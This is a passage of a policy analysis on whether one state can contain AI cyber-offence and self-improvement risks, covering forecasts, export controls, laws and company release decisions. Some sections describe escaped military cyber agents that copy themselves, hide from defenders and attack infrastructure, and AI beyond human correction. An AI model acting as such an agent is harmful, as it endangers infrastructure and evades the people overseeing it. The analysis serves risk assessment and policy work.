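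A nuisance on this scale falls well short of extreme harm, but Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that the damage could be far worse. They expect states to build such agents to threaten electricity, fuel and water supplies, so an escaped military agent would already have the tools to attack them. They also expect rivalry to push states to use these agents before testing them fully. Unlike a robot weapon, which stops when it runs out of fuel or ammunition, an escaped agent could keep copying itself.

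Dubber and Lazar treat the development of these agents as inevitable, which seems too strong. A state that might become a victim of its own weapon has good reason to build in an off switch, or not to build the weapon at all. But an enemy might find the off switch and use it to disable or take over the agent.

If such an agent did spread, the problem would cross borders. Cloud companies and police in many countries would have to remove every copy, because any they missed could start spreading again. A single state could still make its own systems harder for the agent to spread to. After the test on the Zero Energy network, Britain's NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

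### An accident that touches nuclear command

Ee and colleagues do not expect AI agents to make states more willing to start a nuclear war on purpose. They point out that no government treated NotPetya as grounds for war, despite the billions of dollars in damage. Their concern is an accident, which would take five steps:

- A state sends an autonomous agent into a rival's conventional military network. This is assumed, although states have broken into each other's networks for decades without such agents.
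- The agent goes further than its operators intended. Stuxnet and the AI companies' test accidents are observed examples of programs and agents doing this.
- It reaches equipment that also serves nuclear forces. This is assumed, but some satellites and communication networks do support both nuclear and conventional missions.
- The rival mistakes the intrusion for the start of an attack on its nuclear weapons. This is assumed.
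- Its leaders launch before anyone can explain. This is assumed.

In the 1990s, a firewall weakness could have let outsiders send nuclear launch orders to American submarines in the Atlantic. Senior US commanders consider the cyber threat to today's nuclear command systems "fairly minimal", because much of the equipment is old and has few connections. Modernisation is likely to add connections, which would weaken this reassurance.

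AI agents could raise the risk just by making military cyber operations cheap enough to run far more often. Suppose each operation had a 1 in 10,000 chance of touching a nuclear system by mistake. The chance of at least one mistake in a year would be 1 per cent with 100 operations and 39 per cent with 5,000. Most mistakes would probably lead to nothing worse than a diplomatic protest, but one during a crisis would be much more dangerous. A Russian missile takes about 25 minutes to reach the United States, and leaders would have to decide within that time whether to respond.

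Experts from both the United States and China share this concern, according to *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post, 2026). Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University describes how an exchange could escalate without anyone choosing it. One country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country takes the response for an attack and retaliates. The suspicious activity could also come from a criminal's agent rather than a government.

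This scenario would cause more extreme harm than any other considered here, but the evidence is weakest for its most important steps. It also does not require AI, because an ordinary program could make the same mistake. A state can do a good deal on its own to reduce the risk by keeping its nuclear systems separate from other networks and forbidding its AI agents to go near a rival's nuclear systems. But convincing the rival that an intrusion was an accident requires a working line of communication, and in 2024 the Kremlin said its crisis hotline with Washington was not in use.

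### Haste or sabotage near the threshold

Both capabilities appear in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They consider what happens when one state or company comes close to recursive self-improvement. Its rivals may fear permanent defeat and could either drop precautions in a rush to catch up or sabotage the leader's project, first with spying and covert cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with strikes on data centres.

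Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. If every state expects a bid for dominance to fail, none has much reason to make one. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The scenario begins by assuming that a laboratory nears recursive self-improvement. At Anthropic, METR observed only faster research, with people still in charge. The scenario also assumes that rivals would notice in time and believe the lead to be decisive. Race models support the idea that competition can lead to haste, but they do not test how governments behave. If the usual attribution of Stuxnet is right, at least one state has sabotaged a rival's secret programme, but there is no public record of a state doing this to an AI laboratory. The final step, from sabotage to open conflict, is also an assumption.

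Iran went on stockpiling enriched uranium after Stuxnet, so the attack is not an encouraging precedent for sabotage as a means of control. An AI project may be harder to stop, because a developer can keep copies of a model in several places and restart its training elsewhere. The right time to act is also harder to judge. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but METR's investigators could estimate Anthropic's pace only roughly, even while working inside the company. A foreign government with less access could easily strike too late, or too early at a project that was never close to succeeding.

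If the threat worked, it would count against the claim that one state acting alone cannot contain the risk, since a state could restrain a rival without any agreement. But that state would have to accept a risk of war, and it could not restrain projects it had not discovered.

### From one-hour to one-month tasks

Ee and colleagues also estimate when fully autonomous cyber agents might become feasible. They assume that such an agent needs a time horizon of one month at a 50 per cent success rate. If the present horizon is *h* hours and a working month is 167 hours, the number of doublings needed is log₂(167/*h*). Starting from one hour, that is 7.4 doublings, which would take 59 months if the horizon doubles every eight months, or 37 months if it doubles every five.

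Ee and colleagues used two published figures to estimate when AI agents would reach a one-month time horizon. METR's software horizon for GPT-5.2, 6 hours 34 minutes in December 2025, gave late 2028 with a doubling time of seven months. AISI's cyber horizon, 1 hour 20 minutes in about mid-2025, gave the second quarter of 2030 with a doubling time of eight months. Their month was slightly longer, at 192 hours, but this makes little difference.

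Newer figures bring these dates forward. On 20 November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish software tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. Two more doublings would take it from 40 hours to about a working month.

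There is no equally recent figure for cyber tasks because the newest models solved too many of AISI's tests for it to calculate a reliable horizon. The longest test takes an expert 12 hours, so 12 hours is a reasonable guess for the models of April 2026.

| Starting point | Doubling time | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber: 1 hour 20 minutes, mid-2025 | 8 months | Early 2030 |
| Cyber: 1 hour 20 minutes, mid-2025 | 4.7 months | Spring 2028 |
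| Cyber: 12 hours, April 2026 (a guess) | 4.7 months | Autumn 2027 |
| Software: 6 hours 34 minutes, December 2025 | 7 months | September 2028 |
| Software: 40 hours, November 2026 | 3.6 months | Mid-2027 |

The estimate of 2028 to 2030 therefore looks too late if recent trends continue. Forecasts of this kind have also tended to be too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR guessed that the software horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding about 40 hours. Within weeks, a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). By November, the horizon had reached roughly 40 hours.

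The measurements are very uncertain, however. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a gap of more than three and a half doublings. At four months per doubling, that gap equals more than a year of progress.

Some doublings of AI time horizons are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute tasks were almost as difficult for AI as 30-minute tasks. A model could therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to five hours. Because some of the early growth in horizons was easier than it looked, a trend that includes those years may predict later growth poorly.

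A larger doubt is whether success on tests carries over to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data OpenAI and Google have published on their internal AI use. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would delay the dates by 18 months at the current pace. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, so the real delay could be much longer.

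A one-month horizon is only a guess at what a self-sustaining cyber agent would need. Such an agent would also have to hide, pay its bills and coordinate its copies, and the date would depend on whichever of these skills developed last. A 50 per cent success rate might be high enough for a step the agent can easily retry, but far too low for one it can attempt only once without alerting the defenders. Dangerous attacks could come before full autonomy, because a few human operators can take over wherever an agent gets stuck. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which uses the same method to study the software business, rightly describes such dates as what would follow if the trend continued, not as forecasts.

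### Whether self-improvement speeds up or slows down

Time horizons describe what models can do, but not whether AI research would keep accelerating once AI did all of it. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict that many years of progress at today's rate could then happen in months. Whether this happens depends largely on one number, which economists call *r*.

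Let *E* be all the research effort that has ever gone into AI software, and let *A* be the efficiency of that software, meaning how much a fixed set of computers can do with it. Each doubling of *E* produces *r* doublings of *A*, so

*A* = *E*^*r*

Once AI does all the research, better software means more research from the same computers. Research effort then accumulates at a rate proportional to *A*. Two effects compete after each doubling of efficiency. Research is twice as fast, but the next doubling of efficiency requires 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the last one. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

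2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If *r* is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the one before and progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, progress slows down even though no people are involved. If the first doubling takes six months, the model gives these times for ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient:

| *r* | Change in doubling time | Time for ten doublings |
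|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | × 1.19 | 148 months |
| 1.0 | × 1.00 | 60 months |
| 1.2 | × 0.89 | 38 months |
| 2.0 | × 0.71 | 20 months |

At *r* = 1.2 progress accelerates, but a thousandfold gain still takes more than three years. A government could respond in that time if it knew what was happening. At *r* = 2 it would have 20 months, and most of that time would pass before the fastest changes. These times are proportional to the length of the first doubling. If full automation cut it to one month, every time in the table would be six times shorter.

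Some published estimates of *r* are below 1 and others are above it. Economists linked to Epoch AI estimated about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, but their estimates for some other kinds of software, such as computer vision, were above 1 and very uncertain. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for AI research as a whole, with a middle value of 1.2. They concluded that full automation would probably compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and put the chance of compressing more than ten years at about 20 per cent. These figures depend on their judgement of *r* and the other inputs, because nobody has observed fully automated AI research.

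The main objection is that experiments need computing power. Suppose research speed depends on labour and computing power in the proportions Tadepalli used for Anthropic, with an exponent of 0.55 on labour. If the supply of computers is fixed, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the AI workforce but makes research only 2^0.55 (about 1.46) times as fast. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r* − 0.55) times as long as the last, which is 22 per cent longer at *r* = 1.2. Progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1.8.

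Better software can also reduce the computing power that experiments need, which would remove part of this limit. How much depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments or have to train models at full size. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this with data from four leading laboratories and got opposite answers from two versions of their analysis. Researchers could largely make up for scarce computing power in one version, but not in the other, which took account of the growing size of frontier experiments.

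The growth model therefore supports neither confident alarm nor confident dismissal.

### A survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Except for one question about their overall concerns, participants rated only risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

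For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. The experts did this twice, first assuming no new safeguards and then assuming practical, cost-effective ones.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe without new safeguards | With practical safeguards |
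|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |

These three risks had the highest average severity of the 24. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 27 per cent selected weapons and cyberattacks, more than any other risk.

The survey's categories are too broad to show which of the two capabilities worries experts more. "Dangerous capabilities" includes cyber-offence, AI development and self-proliferation, along with skills such as deception and weapons design. "Weapons and cyberattacks" groups cyberattacks with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, so an expert who fears an engineered pandemic but is not very worried about cyberattacks could still have given that category a high score.

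These estimates are probably too high. The experts gave at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe to 18 of the 24 risks. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 85 per cent, which few people seem to believe. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks overlap, but overlap may not fully explain the high figure. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than forecasters with good records. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030, though for a far stricter threshold of 800 million deaths.

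The threshold also makes the results less startling. A loss of $100 billion is about 0.1 per cent of the world's yearly output, and only ten times the highest estimate for NotPetya. An expert could therefore predict a catastrophe while expecting only a larger, AI-assisted NotPetya with few deaths.

The survey is therefore better evidence of which risks experts take seriously than of how likely those risks are. It is also slightly out of date because the last round ended before the first model took over a simulated company network. Saeri and colleagues argue that some of these risks need international coordination, but they did not ask the experts whether one state could manage them alone. When asked who should act, the experts gave most of the responsibility to AI developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

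### Researchers who expect slower change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. They reject both the expectation that superintelligence will soon remake society and the view that little needs to change. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence, partly because they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

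METR's latest tests support the point about open-ended work. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are another reason to doubt that a rising time horizon leads straight to recursive self-improvement, though that reason would weaken if models improved at such tasks too.

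The argument about slow organisations is much less reassuring for cyberattacks, because slow change makes the danger worse if attackers adopt AI faster than hospitals and other institutions do. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan may well agree, since they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. A country can build much of that resilience without waiting for other countries.

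In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026, the AI researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation, much later than many people in the AI industry expect. But Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. If only one in ten such explosions led to AI that humans could not correct, Erdil's estimate would imply a 2 per cent chance of losing control within little more than two years.

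## What single governments and companies have been able to control

Governments and companies have already tried to contain both capabilities on their own, using criminal charges, chip embargoes, safety laws, restricted releases and, in November 2026, a delayed training run. The results of these attempts are more direct evidence than any forecast about whether one state can contain these risks.

### Charging people in other countries

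A state may make laws about what people do abroad, but it may not send police into another country to enforce them without that country's permission. An international court drew this distinction in 1927, in a case about a collision between a French and a Turkish ship, and the distinction still applies to cybercrime. Prosecutors can charge a hacker in another country, but an arrest depends on where the hacker is.

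In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, but none has been arrested. The charges over WannaCry and NotPetya have not led to any arrests either.

Whether a government can arrest a foreign suspect can depend on whether the suspect travels. In November 2021, the US Department of Justice announced charges against two men over attacks using REvil, a ransomware program. Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian, had crossed into Poland the month before. Poland arrested him and later sent him to the United States, where a court sentenced him to more than 13 years in prison. Yevgeniy Polyanin, a Russian, stayed out of reach, although American investigators seized $6.1 million that they traced to him.

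Charges can cost a suspect money and make travel dangerous. That may deter a criminal who wants to spend the proceeds abroad, but it matters much less to an officer whose government will protect him.

### Seizing the machines

Police can sometimes disable an attacker's computers when they cannot arrest the attacker. In December 2023 the FBI, with a court's permission, deleted malicious software from hundreds of routers in American homes and small offices. Hackers working for China had been using the routers to hide their traffic. The FBI acted only on routers in the United States, and restarting a router undid part of the protection.

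An operation against the Qakbot network in August 2023 went much further. Qakbot had infected about 700,000 computers, more than 200,000 of them in the United States. The FBI redirected the network's traffic to its own servers and used them to make infected machines download a program that removed the malware. Six European countries helped. The operation protected people in many countries whose governments had done nothing. But nobody announced any arrests, and Microsoft saw a new version of Qakbot within four months.

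Police could treat an AI agent running on a few rented servers the same way, though if it had copies in several countries, they would probably need help from each country.

### Cutting off chips

A single state can influence AI development most by controlling the supply of chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, including those that Taiwanese factories make for the American company Nvidia. The United States could do this because so few companies supply the industry, but it still needed help from the Netherlands and Japan, where companies make essential chipmaking machines. Both countries tightened their own export rules in 2023.

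The controls have had some effect. Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was getting advanced chips, not money. But DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 chips of a type that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 limits, and the United States took a year to restrict that chip too. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated that smugglers also brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

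Smuggling on this scale matters more for cyberattacks than for self-improvement. Ee and colleagues estimate that a self-sustaining cyber agent would need tens to hundreds of H100 chips, so a thousandth of the middle smuggling estimate could be enough for one. A laboratory competing at the frontier needs hundreds of thousands of chips in working data centres. Chip controls can therefore slow a rival's AI research considerably while doing little to stop a small group from running a model it already has.

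A government can also loosen its own controls. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a more powerful chip than it had been allowed to export, to approved Chinese customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for "holding the line on export controls" while seeking cooperation with China on safety. According to Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he supports three bills. One of them, the Chip Security Act, is meant to reduce smuggling by making it possible to check where exported chips are.

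### Conditions for selling in Europe

A large market gives its government some power over foreign companies. The European Union's AI Act applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer has to assess and reduce that risk, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act's code of practice explains how to do this for risks including cyber offence and loss of control. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but it still has to comply with the Act.

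The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026, which is a serious threat to a company that wants European customers. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover (€900 million on a turnover of €30 billion) and order a model off the market.

The Act does not cover military or national security uses, and it generally leaves out models that a company uses only internally. If an American laboratory ran automated AI research for months on a model it had never offered in Europe, the Commission would probably have no power to inspect it. The rules are therefore better suited to preventing customers from misusing a model than to controlling how a company builds the next one.

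### California's law on internal use

California can fill part of this gap because several leading laboratories are based there. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish their safety procedures. They must also regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. These thresholds are hundreds of times lower than those of Shevlane and colleagues.

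California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. OpenAI took 29 days to email Australia after its security team documented the Medicare breach, so a similar deadline in Australia might have brought the email two weeks sooner. But most incidents on California's list involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, so the breach would probably not have qualified.

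The law mainly requires transparency and does not give the state a general power to stop a dangerous training run. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic's planned stock market listing could value the company at $2 trillion, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, so the maximum fine for one violation would be about one two-millionth of that valuation. Damage to the company's reputation would probably matter more.

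Most countries have weaker tools. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. In each of three areas, fewer than 30 per cent of them (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements: controlling how AI is deployed, governing open-source AI, and sharing reports of incidents and near misses. Many states have therefore not yet done what they could do alone, which makes it harder to tell how much of their weakness comes from the risks crossing borders.

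### A company chooses who gets access

In April 2026, Anthropic chose, without any law requiring it, to give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. The first group included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) reports that Anthropic added 150 organisations in fifteen countries in June.

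A repair by one of these companies could protect hospitals that had never heard of the project. But a hospital or government could not use the model to search its own software for flaws unless Anthropic gave it access. News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing.

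The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026) cites a press report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the US National Security Agency to conduct offensive cyber operations. If the report is right, the company helped one government attack others while restricting the release of its strongest model to keep it from criminals, so defenders were not the only ones to benefit from its work.

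### The American order of June 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026 the US government showed that it could overrule Anthropic's decisions about access. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, were subject to export controls. The controls covered every location outside the United States and every foreign person inside it.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the government acted after another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards. Officials had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, but it did not. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic described the problem as narrow and said it had not received detailed written evidence. The law firm knew of no earlier American use of export controls of this kind.

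Anthropic turned both models off for all customers, including Americans. The government withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026).

The order worked quickly because the models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. Although it was aimed at foreigners, it also cut off American users. It applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, so the government could presumably use the same power to interrupt research inside a laboratory. This is good evidence that the developer's home state can stop the use of a closed model almost at once. It also shows that other states have little say. A European hospital that relied on one of the models for its cyber defence would have lost it without its own government having any part in the decision.

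### Britain's loss of access

In September, Anthropic did not give AISI access to its new model, Mythos 5.1, before release. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing of one of its models.

Ruberry described this as Anthropic declining to submit the model, but Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back from AISI until American officials had tested them. An official said the aim was to secure American systems first. Anthropic, which had limited Mythos 5.1 to organisations in the United States, said it was working with the government to give more partners access.

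Britain's AISI has £360 million in government funding, while its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. The British funding paid for expertise but did not give Britain the right to see the models.

On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would keep its early access after all. According to Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, Narayan had reportedly lobbied for this and said Britain had worked closely with the United States. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI has since published its test of GPT-6.2 Astra, which shows that it does have access, but that access still depends on the goodwill of American companies and their government.

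AJ Bell reports that, while the model was being withheld, Britain's Cabinet Office said of AI risks that "no country can tackle them alone". The episode supports that view for Britain, but the United States could decide by itself when an ally saw a model, and use the delay to protect its own systems.

### How long a restriction lasts

Restricted release stops being useful once attackers can download a comparable model. AISI estimated in July that this takes four to seven months for cyber tasks. In a test that month, the open-weight model Kimi K3 got about as far through a simulated network as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had got through one of the same length. This rough comparison suggests a gap of about five months, although the two tests may have allowed the models different amounts of computing.

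Amodei gives a somewhat longer estimate, writing that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). His estimate concerns AI in general rather than cyber skills. Together, the two estimates would put the arrival of an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview between August 2026 and April 2027.

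The NCSC saw AI-assisted attacks rise from September, which fits this timing. But some of the attackers used closed models, so open weights cannot explain the whole rise.

The value of a head start of a few months depends on how fast defenders work. In a hypothetical example, a group of organisations that repairs half of its remaining flaws every two months would repair 82 per cent of them in five months. A group that needed six months to repair half would repair only 44 per cent in that time, and the flaws left over would then be exposed to anyone who could download a capable model. The same head start could therefore be worth a lot to a browser company and rather little to a hospital.

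The Chinese government could lengthen the gap considerably by stopping the publication of China's open-weight models, which are the best available. The United States cannot make that decision for China. The gap would probably not become permanent, because American and European developers also publish open models.

### Defence at home

A government can look for flaws in its own systems without anyone's permission. Narayan also announced a task force to protect British government systems from AI-driven attacks. Stan reports that two pilot projects had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weak spots. Some may turn out to be harmless, and the rest still have to be repaired, but Britain can do that whatever other countries do.

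Private companies are harder for governments to control. After AISI's first tests of Mythos Preview, the British government published an open letter asking company boards to make cybersecurity a priority, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The letter does not require companies, such as a hospital's supplier, to install patches, though legislation could.

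Partial success is still worthwhile. If criminals attacked each of a country's 1,000 hospitals once, with a 12 per cent chance of getting in, they would break into about 120. If 900 hospitals improved their defences enough to cut that chance to 2 per cent, the total would fall to about 30 (18 of the improved hospitals and 12 of the others). Attackers might then concentrate on the other 100, which would make the gain smaller. But the country would not need a treaty, an arrest or control over any foreign AI company to achieve it.

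Countries outside the United States depend on foreign technology for their cyber defence when the best tools for finding flaws are American. Csernatoni and Pawlak therefore want the European Union to invest in its own AI defences and rely less on American models. A European model would protect Europe from another sudden order like the one in June, but building it would take years, and it might not match the most advanced models.

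A country can do much less to defend itself against self-improving agents. Good backups can limit the damage from an escaped agent that attacks computers, but they don't make a foreign laboratory's next model controllable. To reduce that danger, the country would have to influence how the laboratory works.

### Six weeks that may be worth three days

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so mainly to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei said he could extend it if progress on safety and security was not good enough by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address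 security*).

The AI Futures Project estimated that this would delay dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who published the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it is slightly too low.

The main assumption is that research and development continue during the six weeks. Anthropic's staff and its existing models can keep testing ideas, improving training methods and writing code. The company loses only the extra help the new model would have given in that time and what staff would have learned from training it.

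The loss can be so small because it depends on how much better the next model is than the one already in use. If the new model would have made research 6 per cent faster, having it for six extra weeks would have added 6 per cent of 42 days, or about two and a half days of progress. If it would have doubled the speed of research, the same six weeks would have added 42 days. The AI Futures Project's model is more complicated, but its result depends on the same difference.

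Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American competitors are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of that length may substantially affect Anthropic's revenue by postponing sales of its next model, but it could still have little effect on the company's research.

The estimate also leaves out the delay's main purpose. If better security prevents someone from stealing the model, the benefit could be far greater than that of slowing progress by three days. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which could matter more than the delay. Two to three days is a reasonable estimate of how much the delay slows AI down, but it does not measure how much safer the next model will be.

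In September, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (quoted in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). If he is right about the timing, a few days would give other countries almost no time to prepare.

### Rules that would slow research more

Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to develop later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests such rules with the AI Futures Project's model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable.

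| Measure | Modelled delay | What it delays | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
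| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15 per cent cap on computing for capabilities research | About a year | An intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |

A waiting period can delay progress by more than its own length, because slower research makes the next model arrive later, and that model then has to wait too. But the effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. A cap on computing has a more immediate effect because it allows fewer experiments. In Larsen and Dean's example, capabilities research falls from 64 per cent of a company's computing to 19 per cent, and the company uses much of the freed computing to serve customers.

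Lifland and a co-author think the best policy would combine caps on AI R&D compute with deployment lags, if politics allowed it (elifland and romeo, 2026, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*).

All these figures come from people who build or use models of a process that nobody has observed. Gould and Bostock's results do not independently confirm Lifland's, because both use the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland also assumes, generously, that the 60- to 90-day wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A company that could keep using minor updates without waiting would lose less time. The ranking of the measures is probably more reliable than the estimated number of days.

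### How much time one country could buy

A US law could apply these limits to all the leading American laboratories at once, which Anthropic cannot do by delaying its own model. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, even though the group prefers an international plan.

In his September essay, Amodei argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A 15 per cent cap might provide the first of those years. But if American companies are only 6 to 12 months ahead, a year's delay could eliminate their lead. That would depend on how much Chinese developers slowed down when they had less American work to learn from, and on how effective chip controls remained. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

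Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and to resume slowly if negotiations fail. Amodei thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first and believes companies can build it safely.

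Much of their disagreement is about how long it will take to learn to control much more capable AI. The United States could plausibly gain a few months for this by itself, but if it takes ten years, no lead that anyone has measured would be long enough.

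## What states have declared and agreed together

A pause in AI development longer than the American lead would need China's agreement, and arresting a hacker abroad needs the help of the country where the hacker lives. Governments have negotiated over AI since 2023 and over cyberattacks for much longer. In some of the resulting agreements, states only acknowledge that they share a risk. In others they commit to act on it, and a few agreements are meant to set up arrangements that officials can use. A state can sign a declaration without changing what it does, so the type of agreement matters as much as its wording.

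### Declarations and red lines

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the summit focused explicitly on advanced capabilities and extreme risks, while bodies such as the United Nations and the G20 were working on a much wider set of issues. Two further statements followed within seven months.

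| Statement | Who signed | On cyberattack | On replication or self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union | Governments are "especially concerned" about risks in areas such as "cybersecurity and biotechnology" | Nothing specific, though it mentions "unintended issues of control" |
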